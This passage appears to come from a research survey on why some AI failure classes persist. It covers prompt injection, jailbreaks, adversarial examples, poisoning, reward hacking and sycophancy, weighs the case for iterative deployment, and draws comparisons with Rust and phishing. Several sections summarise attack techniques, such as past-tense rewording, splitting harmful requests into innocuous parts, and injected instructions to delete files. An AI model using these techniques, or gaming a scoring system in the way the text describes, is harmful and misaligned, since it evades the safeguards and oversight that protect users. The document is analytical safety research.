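| Claude's stray characters | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
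| Claude's misrouted requests | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Known glitch tokens | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Partly" under automatic checks means that a program can catch only some of the failures. For example, it can detect that an agent sent a forbidden email, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted the agent to follow an instruction in a document. It can identify exact copies of training data in a model's output, but not always which copies contain private information.

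Every persistent class has two properties that no quickly fixed failure has: its cause is spread through what the model learned, and it depends at least partly on a useful ability. The number of triggers predicts persistence poorly, since Claude's stray characters could appear in answers to countless different requests and were still fixed quickly. A failure can also be fixed quickly without an automatic check, as GPT-4o's was, because OpenAI could restore the previous version.

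A failure can persist without an adversary, as hallucination has. But when there is an adversary, a fix has to reach a lower failure rate, because attackers can keep trying.

Differential privacy is a proven remedy for part of the memorization problem, but memorization persists because few developers accept the loss of accuracy. But a fix's drawbacks alone don't predict that a failure will persist, since Anthropic accepted slightly less efficient software to fix Claude's dropped tokens.

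Rando and colleagues checked six research problems for seven difficulties, such as having no clear definition of success or no limit on the attacker's inputs. Backdoors and other data poisoning had all seven, prompt injection had six, and membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data) had only three. The list contains only unsolved problems that involve an adversary, so it cannot show which difficulties separate these from solved ones.

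### Weaknesses in generated code

Programs written by language models were not among the cases that suggested the six properties, so they provide a further check on them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive releases from each. The models solved 119 programming tasks 100 times each, and the researchers ran the resulting programs on attack inputs. For each type of weakness, they calculated the share of working programs that failed the security test.

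Security weaknesses in the code that models write come from what the model learned, but a program can check for them and fixing them often takes little effort. Many became rarer, and in OpenAI's largest models the rate fell to zero for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on a web page. A failure therefore does not always persist when its cause is spread throughout what the model learned. However, the test tasks were public, so some newer models may have trained on them.

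The rate of log injection vulnerabilities stayed near the maximum in every model family and release. In this attack, someone puts a line break into the input to forge an entry in the program's log. The program could prevent this by removing line breaks. The rate for HTTP response splitting, a similar attack on the headers of a web response, also stayed near the maximum except in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 avoided this vulnerability in more than half of its working programs, but the next release lost part of that gain.

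Log injection and cross-site scripting have the same scores on all six properties, but only log injection persisted everywhere, probably because developers made little effort to train against it. Developers mostly advertise how often a model's code works, and Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest adding log injection to the training data. Neglect may also explain why new vocabularies keep introducing glitch tokens, although Land and Bartolo published ways to prevent them in 2024. The six properties cannot predict whether anyone will seriously try to fix a failure, so at best they predict whether it will survive such an attempt.

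### Memory-safety bugs

Conventional computing has a longer record of persistent failures. One of the most important is the memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. If a program reserves space for 8 characters and copies in 12, the last 4 overwrite something else, and an attacker who chooses them may be able to take control. Much of the world's system software was written in C and C++, where the programmer has to prevent this each time. According to the Android Open Source Project, these bugs had been the largest source of vulnerabilities in Android since its first release.

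Memory safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026, *SoK*) to below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the lower share does not merely reflect an increase in other bugs.

Google achieved this largely by writing new code in Rust. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks the language's memory rules. Further checks stop the program while it is running if it tries to read past the end of a list. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers must make sure themselves that the code follows some of these rules.

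By late 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. At the historical rate for Google's C and C++ code, about 1,000 per million lines, that much code would have had about 5,000. A single case gives only a rough estimate, and people have had less time to find bugs in the newer code, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

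Adopting Rust also saved Google work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Earlier protections had reduced performance and productivity, and Rust removed much of that burden along with the bugs.

Rust does not repair the old code, and language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. This figure covers all kinds of bugs in software whose age is known, not only memory-safety bugs.

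### Phishing and its AI counterparts

Phishing, in which someone imitates a trusted sender to obtain information or money, shows no such decline. The University of Chicago describes it as increasingly common and puts the losses at billions of dollars a year. UC San Diego reports an eight-month randomized trial in which researchers sent ten phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of its health system. Recently completing the annual security training made no significant difference to how often employees fell for the messages. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the reduction from training at 1.7%.

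Phishing and memory-safety bugs both involve attackers who adapt and more possible inputs than anyone could test. But a compiler can check whether code follows Rust's memory rules without knowing what an attacker will try, while no program can reliably tell whether an email asking for payment is genuine. A company also cannot stop employees from acting on emails, because their jobs sometimes require it.

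Prompt injection is the AI failure most like phishing, and a common remedy for both is training the target to resist deception. This training has worked better on models than on employees at UC San Diego, partly because a developer can retrain a model once and distribute it to everyone. CaMeL makes part of prompt injection more like a memory safety problem, because conventional software enforces the security rules. Adversarial examples also resemble phishing, because attackers adapt and developers have no separate component to replace.

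Training-data extraction resembles memory-safety bugs before Rust, when the known protections had serious drawbacks. A form of differential privacy with smaller drawbacks could change that, although Feldman's argument about rare examples suggests that some accuracy would still be lost. Backdoors from dishonest suppliers also partly resemble memory-safety bugs, because a buyer who controls the training can prevent them.

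Hallucination, shortcuts and sycophancy need no attacker, so they fit neither comparison well. Like phishing, they are hard to catch without an automatic check. When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or a formal proof, it can reject a wrong one before anyone relies on it.

Generated code offers the closest equivalent to a safer programming language. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on tasks in which a program has to load data from an untrusted source. Across all the models, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had supplied. The same models wrote no insecure JavaScript programs, because the JavaScript loader was safe by default.

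### The limits of twelve cases

Twelve cases are too few to establish a general rule, and three of them come from a single Anthropic incident. Anyone scoring the cases now knows which failures persisted, and may be more inclined to label a cause as spread if the failure persisted and local if engineers repaired it. The test for a spread cause makes this worse because it depends on whether engineers could restore an earlier version, which is almost the same as whether a quick repair is possible.

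The results also depend on how broadly one defines each failure. If the flattery from GPT-4o's update counts as an episode of sycophancy rather than a separate failure, the table has one fewer failure that was fixed quickly. If all glitch tokens count as one class, that class has persisted since January 2023 despite scoring "no" on every property, so a spread cause and a shared ability no longer perfectly separate the persistent failures from the fixed ones.

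The table is also subject to selection bias. Failures that persist attract benchmarks and research papers, while many that disappear with better training leave little record. DeepSeek-V3's mistake in counting letters, which DeepSeek-R1 did not repeat, is an example of a failure that disappeared. The table probably omits many learned failures like this, which makes a spread cause look like a stronger predictor of persistence than it is.

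A fairer test would use a complete list of failures, including those still open, with their dates of discovery and any repair. Such records exist for parts of conventional software. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports vulnerabilities to vendors and publishes the dates. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found a median of 25 days for vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed after disclosure, but these were ordinary bugs in software packages that language-model projects use. Both studies' medians also exclude vulnerabilities that nobody fixed, which matter most for studying persistence.

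Comparable records of AI model behaviour are hard to find. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know when a failure stopped or which change stopped it. Santos de Moura and colleagues come closer to such a record by tracking the same weaknesses through successive releases, but they cover only generated code and do not record when developers learned of each weakness or tried to remove it.

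### Predictions for a new failure

If engineers can remove a failure by replacing a component or restoring an earlier version, it should disappear within one model generation once they try. A failure that comes from what the model learned should take longer, but deliberate training should make it rare within two or three generations if a program can check for it and blocking it has few drawbacks. If a learned failure depends on a useful ability and no program can check for it reliably, developers will probably still have only mitigations after three years. That outcome is more likely when an adversary is trying to trigger the failure, because some attacks can succeed even at a low failure rate.

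Santos de Moura and colleagues found a recent failure that can test the middle prediction. When a task involves searching text, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek often treat the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make the search use excessive computing resources. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, which avoids the problem. A program can test for this weakness automatically. If developers train against it and it is still common three generations later, the prediction is wrong. The test requires independent evidence that they trained against it, because otherwise any failed prediction could be blamed on neglect.

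A lasting fix for prompt injection through training alone would be stronger evidence against this explanation of persistence. To count as a fix, the model would have to withstand many thousands of adaptive attacks by independent testers while still following legitimate instructions in documents.

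## Research strategy after a decade without a solution

Researchers disagree about how to look for such a fix, and even about whether their field is making progress. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many published defences, said in a 2024 talk that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere", as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. He also co-wrote the position paper by Rando and colleagues, which warns that work on language models could waste another decade.

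### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, a fixed limit and an obvious measure of success. Rando and colleagues argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Membership inference, determining whether an example was in a model's training data, has become harder to define. With a small classifier, researchers can leave some images out of training and check whether an attack distinguishes them from the training images. But a language model may be able to recount much of the plot of Harry Potter even if the novel was not in its training data, because reviews and Wikipedia retell it. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot reliably assemble a set of texts that were left out of it.

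Jailbreaks are harder to solve than attacks on images. With an image, an attacker can follow the gradient, and a developer can run the same search during training. Text is made of separate tokens that can't be changed by tiny amounts, and no formula measures how harmful an answer is. Researchers therefore search for prompts that make the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that", and this search is often little better than random. In the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, people found stronger attacks than programs did. Developers can't train a model against the worst attacks if they can't generate them automatically.

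Poisoning is harder to evaluate because researchers need a comparable model trained without the poisoned data, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

### Whether small perturbations were the right problem

Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether its goal is real-world security or scientific understanding. An attack on a real product can be worth reporting even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For scientific work, they recommend studying formal, bounded sub-problems, as researchers did with small perturbations to images.

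Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether that problem had much to do with security. They found no convincing example of a real system that someone could attack only with an imperceptible change. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A pirate streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because viewers won't mind.

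They also tested the best defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own limit on pixel changes. When they changed the background without limit but kept the digit legible, the model got every image wrong. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle typically produced an error within about six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh errors on ordinary images against errors under attack. He argued that the weighting should depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

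Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for security. They value the problem because it let researchers compare methods and expose false claims. That is a good reason to use bounded problems in science, but Gilmer and colleagues' experiment shows that a good score may be weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

### Average and worst cases

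Some researchers reply that progress looks slow because the field has finally taken on real problems. For example, it could have studied jailbreaks limited to a short prefix, but it chose to study attackers who can write anything. This may be a better problem, but it does not make progress easier to measure.

Another reply is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but never give a picture of a cat that label, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

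Layered safeguards may also be enough in practice, even if the model itself remains vulnerable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that a filter can check a chatbot's answer for harm, while an image classifier returns only a label. In support of this view, Anthropic's auto mode protected Opus 4.8 in nearly all the browser scenarios that testers could otherwise break. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that outsiders cannot thoroughly test safeguards that are complex and secret.

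They also concede that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think this is mostly because typical attacks work less often, which is progress in the average case. Security depends on the worst case, meaning whether any attack works, and they see hardly any improvement there.

A model's low average loss rate can hide a scenario in which attackers would succeed far more often. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li present a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which automated attackers revise their attacks over 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.3% of the contests and GPT-5.4 lost 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus lost 60% and GPT-5.4 only 7%. The published figures are consistent with 15 contests per scenario for each model. If so, about 9 of Opus's 26 defeats came from that scenario.

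The position paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but its argument was circulating by early 2025, before the newest results on prompt injection. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attackers broke far fewer scenarios with Opus 5 than with Opus 4.8. A scenario counted as broken if any of ten attempts succeeded, so the measure is closer to a worst case than to an average over attempts. The result suggests the worst case can improve too, at least against those testers.

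### What each strategy would have to show

The main strategies need different kinds of evidence.

| Strategy | Result that would show it works |
|---|---|
| Bounded toy problems | A defence that solves the problem also resists attacks outside its limits |
| Larger models and more inference compute | Attack success falls towards zero, even when attackers also spend more |
| Architectures that mark the source of text | Outside text cannot act as an instruction, but the model can still use its content |
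| Automated attackers in training | The trained model resists attackers that other people developed separately |
| Raising the attacker's cost | Even the cheapest successful attack costs more than it is worth |

Schwinn and colleagues propose a bounded problem in which researchers train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden phrase. The researchers would know that a successful input exists, and a program could check whether an attack had found one. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may miss real weaknesses. For example, people, not automated attacks, discovered that rewriting harmful requests in the past tense was once enough to jailbreak most leading models.

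**Scale and inference compute.** Making models larger has improved robustness little without special training. Zaremba and colleagues increased inference compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. When a web page told the model to output a particular word, longer reasoning reduced attack success to zero in most settings. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

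An attacker who could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the model reasoned, often by removing the obvious harmful purpose. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules more than weak reasoning, since some of the answers may have been permissible. Extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but someone still has to write the rule, and the model still has to distinguish instructions from data.

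Later tests found similar limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, studied 12 open models. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed with more reasoning. The injected instructions were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover adaptive attacks.

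Longer reasoning can even help an attacker who can read it. Wu and colleagues found that one model's reasoning stayed free of the unwanted content about 90% of the time at first, but less than 20% of the time as the reasoning grew longer. This matters little if the attacker only wants to change the final answer, but a secret is lost as soon as it appears in reasoning the attacker can see.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a version of o1 still misclassified 39% of a set of adversarial images at the highest reasoning level shown. They then told three other models to ignore text in an image, while an attacker used gradients to make the models repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training, but did not protect the model with none. They conclude that inference compute helps most when a model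 is already fairly robust, so it supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it.

**Marking the source of text.** Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to separate data from instructions as a condition for safe behaviour. CaMeL enforces part of that separation outside the model. An architecture that enforced it inside the model would have to distinguish data from instructions even when outside text imitates the style of the user's messages or the model's own reasoning. It would also have to let a user authorise instructions in a document, a problem that CaMeL and similar systems have not solved.

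**Automated attackers.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends larger-scale adversarial training but warns that testers regularly miss failures before release. Training can only cover known attacks. By pooling three attacking models, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. A developer who trains against a single attacker may therefore miss much of what others would find, and testing with that same attacker would not reveal those gaps.

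**Increasing the attacker's work.** Cryptographers judge a system by how much work an attacker needs to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks of small open models. They measured how many arithmetic operations each attack needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests, including those used by any attacking model and by the model that judged the answers.

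| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using gradients | 20.0 trillion operations | 399.7 trillion | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 2.8 times |

Attacking the larger model with gradients took much more compute, but an attacker would use a template instead. In another model, Qwen3-4B, safety training somewhat increased the compute needed for the two less demanding attacks, but raised the success rate of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%.

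These attacks also take little computation in absolute terms. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one processor for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes per request. The other attacks took less than 20 seconds each. At that level, a twentyfold increase would not deter anyone. Operation counts leave out an attacker's own time and the risk of losing an account, which may matter more with commercial models.

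### Why weak evaluations survive

Developers of defences have had good advice on testing for years. Carlini (2018) published *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* and later replaced it with a longer guide written with colleagues. Weak testing persists partly because researchers gain more from a good benchmark score than from a test that might undermine it.

Other researchers used to correct such results. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading venues that later attacks defeated, but expect fewer of these checks for language models because they take more computing and human effort. Nasr and colleagues' attack on twelve defences shows that researchers still do them. Faulty tests have also become harder to spot. One useful warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input, but this sign has become less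 reliable. Automated attacks on language models often fail in this way, so the failure no longer shows whether a defence merely makes its weaknesses harder to find.

Static test sets also make defences look better than they are, because they contain only attacks collected beforehand. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests on the first turn and in 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. A test that stopped after one attempt would have missed nearly all of these successes. Some of the increase would occur even if attackers didn't adapt, since at least one of 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, would succeed 14% of the time.

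Automated judges can cause the opposite error by making attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with more than 6,400 human ratings and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample contained only answers that another automated judge had labeled harmful, so it probably included unusually many difficult cases. But attacks also select for such cases. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, so a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would almost certainly report a success even if every answer were harmless. Ehghaghi and colleagues also relied on an automated judge, which makes their success rates less certain.

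Unannounced changes to closed models also make tests hard to repeat. In 2023, researchers found attacks on open models that also worked on commercial ones, and some companies soon updated their models to resist them. Schwinn and colleagues write that outsiders still cannot tell whether those companies made the models more robust or only blocked the known attacks. They suggest that companies give researchers access to unchanging versions for a guaranteed period. Others could then repeat a test, but the company would have to keep running a version with known weaknesses.

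## What persistent failures imply for correcting AI systems by iteration

Companies change their models often, partly because they expect to learn from each release. This approach leaves an unfixed failure class for the next version to fix. A class that persists through many versions can do harm the whole time, and some failures might do so much harm at once that no later version could repair the damage.

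### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, explains why the company favours what it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work of a person, to arrive in one sudden step. It therefore treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. In that case, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use reveals threats and gives society time to adapt.

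OpenAI considers lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, the company might give it only to trusted users, or release its outputs instead of the model itself.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a stronger claim in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, in which they put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes their main reasons in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that developers can inspect and change everything inside a model, unlike a human brain. Developers can also test a model in many simulated situations, resetting its memory each time so that it cannot adapt to the tests. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another critical reply, quotes their argument that more capable systems will stay controllable because each generation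 of controllable AI can help to control the next, so "it looks like this process can continue indefinitely".

### Four premises against relying on it

The persistent failure classes suggest an argument against relying on iteration:

1. Some failure classes have stayed unfixed for years despite great effort.
2. The alignment failures that matter most resemble these classes.
3. Developers release systems that still have them.
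4. The same failure does more harm in a more capable system.

If all four premises are true, developers will keep releasing systems whose known failures become more dangerous faster than anyone can fix them. The evidence is stronger for some of the premises than for others.

### Great effort and falling rates

Adversarial examples remain unfixed after thousands of papers, which is evidence that iteration can fail even when researchers try hard. Other classes are weaker evidence. Log injection in generated code, for example, probably persisted because developers hardly tried to train against it, so we can learn little from it about what iteration can achieve.

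A failure class can also become much rarer without being fixed. This happened with prompt injection in Anthropic's browser tests run without safeguards, and with hallucination in the best models. A lower rate helps less, however, where attackers can try more often.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares prompt injection to attacks that corrupt a program's memory, because both let the attacker write any valid input. It describes safety fine-tuning as an attempt to add security to an existing design, and predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Android's history fits this prediction, since memory-safety bugs became rare after Google began writing new code in a safer language. Developers had learned from deployed systems which bugs mattered most, but patching those systems did not eliminate memory-safety bugs as a class.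 Iteration may therefore work for some persistent failures only if developers are willing to replace the design.

### Whether alignment has an adversary

Adversarial examples and prompt injection are so hard to fix largely because of attackers. Alignment failures often have no attacker. For example, nobody outside OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o flatter its users. If that difference is decisive, the record of broken defences is weak evidence about alignment.

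The usual reply is that optimization can find a system's mistakes without an attacker. Suppose a program scores plans and an AI system looks for the plan with the highest score. One plan in a million is harmful but gets a perfect score by mistake, and one in 100 million deserves a perfect score. A system that proposes one random plan will almost never propose one of these harmful plans. A system that searches a billion plans will find about 1,000 of them, along with about 10 plans that deserve their perfect scores. If it chooses at random among the plans with perfect scores, it will pick a harmful one about 99% of the time, even though nobody attacked the scoring program and the system was not searching for harmful plans.

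Ordinary tests can miss such errors completely. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million random ones. But the boundary it learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres.

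A flawed objective can also come from the training data. If people click "thumbs up" only when they are satisfied, training cannot distinguish a model that optimizes for their satisfaction from one that optimizes for the click. The two behave differently only in situations where a click is easier to get than satisfaction, and a capable optimizer may search for those situations.

How far this reply applies depends on how hard a system optimizes. Training a model to imitate data puts little pressure on it to search for extreme cases. Image generators produce faces with nostrils although no programmer specified them, which weakens an older worry that AI would leave out something essential to what people value. But customers also want AI that finds solutions nobody has thought of. A developer who rewards unusual solutions will sometimes reward an exploit of the scoring system, because both look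 like unexpected ways to get a high score.

In adversarial training, developers run the same search themselves and train the model on what it finds. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found that this can bring a model's judgments closer to people's. They altered photographs to fool adversarially trained classifiers, and the changes also affected what people saw when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The largest changes had a Euclidean length of 30, while two typical photographs in the collection are about 130 apart. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people.

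This is good evidence that adversarial training can do more than suppress a few known errors, but the method is hard to apply to alignment. With images, developers assume that a small change doesn't change the correct label. They have no comparable rule for which changes to a plan leave it acceptable, so people would have to judge a very large number of strange plans. Gaziv and colleagues also showed that a search can find inputs that change human judgments, which makes people less reliable as the final check.

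Jailbreaks are also a poor analogy because they aren't evidence that a model has goals of its own. Belrose and Pope call them a method of controlling AI, since a jailbroken model does what a person tells it to. The same is true of a hijacked agent, though it follows instructions from the wrong person. But both failures show that a model trained to follow a rule can still break it on unusual inputs, and alignment depends on getting models to follow rules on those inputs too.

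Measurements of alignment failures are mixed too. In Chen and colleagues' study, retraining closed more of the gap for reward hacking and deception than for hallucination or sycophancy. The study used small models and did not include attackers who adapted to the training. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, instead treats current failures as early signs that AI is very hard to control in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. This disagreement dates back to at least 2018, when MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, described the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of his two critical disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

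The resemblance is therefore strongest for systems that search hard for a high score people cannot check, and much weaker for a chatbot whose failures ordinary users can see.

### Releasing and withholding

Developers plainly release systems with persistent failures. They offer agents that read outside text, and every major chatbot still hallucinates.

Developers sometimes hold systems back. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI paused access to a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations did not cover. OpenAI built new evaluations from these failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concluded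 that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

These cases weaken the claim that developers will release anything. They also show that iteration can begin inside a company, where a failure reaches fewer people. But OpenAI held back both models for reasons other than a failure class known for years. Developers and customers may come to accept old failures as normal and react only to new ones.

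Whether iteration works also depends on how much evidence of danger a company requires before it holds a model back. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a 2025 statement. He argued that the statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a failure appears only after release, that evidence would come too late to hold the model back.

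### Recorded harm so far

A hijacked chatbot in 2022 could produce an embarrassing answer, while a hijacked agent in 2026 may be able to delete files or send money. The potential harm has clearly grown, but there is much less evidence that actual harm has.

The security organisation OWASP published a new list of the ten main risks of language-model applications on 4 August 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that security practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running. Prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave practitioners' votes about three times as much weight as the incidents.

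OWASP attributes the difference to companies' defensive efforts, which keep successful attacks out of public databases. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, also takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. They may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. Comparing incidents at well-defended and poorly defended companies would help distinguish the two explanations. Some thefts may also go unnoticed, because a successful injection can hide what the agent has done.

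Misinformation, by contrast, was one of the most common risks in OWASP's incident data, but practitioners did not rank it highly and it came only seventh on the final list. The category includes errors from hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Hallucination, which needs no attacker, may therefore have caused more recorded harm than prompt injection.

In a 2026 study, Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases common in these attacks, used Gemini to assess whether each fit the surrounding text, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections they found were pranks, instructions on how AI should summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

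The researchers found a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete a user's files, but these were crude and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. The archive also contains only public pages, so it could not reveal attacks sent by email, such as EchoLeak. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published similar evidence the same week.

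Google expects prompt injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It reasons that earlier AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. More capable systems are more valuable targets, and attackers can now use AI agents to prepare attacks at lower cost. The evidence supports this forecast, but by August 2026 prompt injection had not become a leading source of recorded harm.

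Capable models can also do harm without any injection. Claw Times, an unsigned news site, summarises an OWASP review of eight incidents from January to April 2026. In one, attackers used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies. This supports the premise that capability increases harm, but here the people giving the instructions misused the model.

### When a fix takes longer than a model generation

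Suppose a developer releases a new generation every six months and discovers a failure class in the first one. The number of uses stays the same, but each failure does twice as much harm as in the previous generation. The table shows the total harm done before a fix arrives, as a multiple of the harm the failure would do during the whole first generation.

| Time to a fix | Generations affected | Failure rate stays the same | Rate halves each generation | Rate falls by three quarters each generation |
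|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 months | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 36 months | 6 | 63 | 6 | 1.97 |
| No fix | All | Grows ever faster | Grows by 1 each generation | Never exceeds 2 |

If the fix arrives within the first generation, the speed of capability growth has little effect on total harm. If it arrives later, total harm depends on whether the failure rate falls faster than the harm per failure rises. Even without a fix, a developer can keep total harm small if mitigation improves fast enough. With a constant failure rate, a three-year delay causes 126 times as much harm as a three-month delay.

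Iteration has worked much better on some real, still unfixed failure classes than on others. The share of browser scenarios that attackers could break fell by 86% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which is faster than in the last column. The share of attacked images that the best CIFAR-10 classifier gets wrong fell by less than a quarter between late 2020 and 2026.

Unfixed failure classes can also accumulate. If a developer released a new generation every six months, each generation introduced one new class, and each class took three years to fix, the developer would eventually have six open at any time. Some could combine, as when a hijacked agent also produces a false explanation of what it did.

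*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a similar timing problem in research on how models work internally. Having a model's parameters is a reason for hope, but working out what they do is slow. Researchers may come to understand today's models well only after it is too late to help with more capable ones.

The table is based on the assumptions that harm is additive and that developers can always continue after a failure. Neither assumption holds if a single failure could do irreversible damage.

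### Failures that first appear when repair is impossible

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that developers will have to align AI on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if they failed on that try, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

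How hard a failure is to fix is separate from whether it does irreversible harm before it is fixed. OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's flattery in days, but a failure that was just as easy to reverse would still be catastrophic if it did irreversible harm in the first hour. Researchers have failed to fix adversarial examples for thirteen years, but they have been able to keep trying because a mislabelled test image harms no one.

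To get from persistence to Yudkowsky's conclusion, one needs further premises:

- Some dangerous failure does not appear in weaker systems, or stays hidden there.
- When it does appear, the harm is irreversible.
- Developers cannot produce the failure deliberately in a weaker system and find a remedy that still works in the stronger one.

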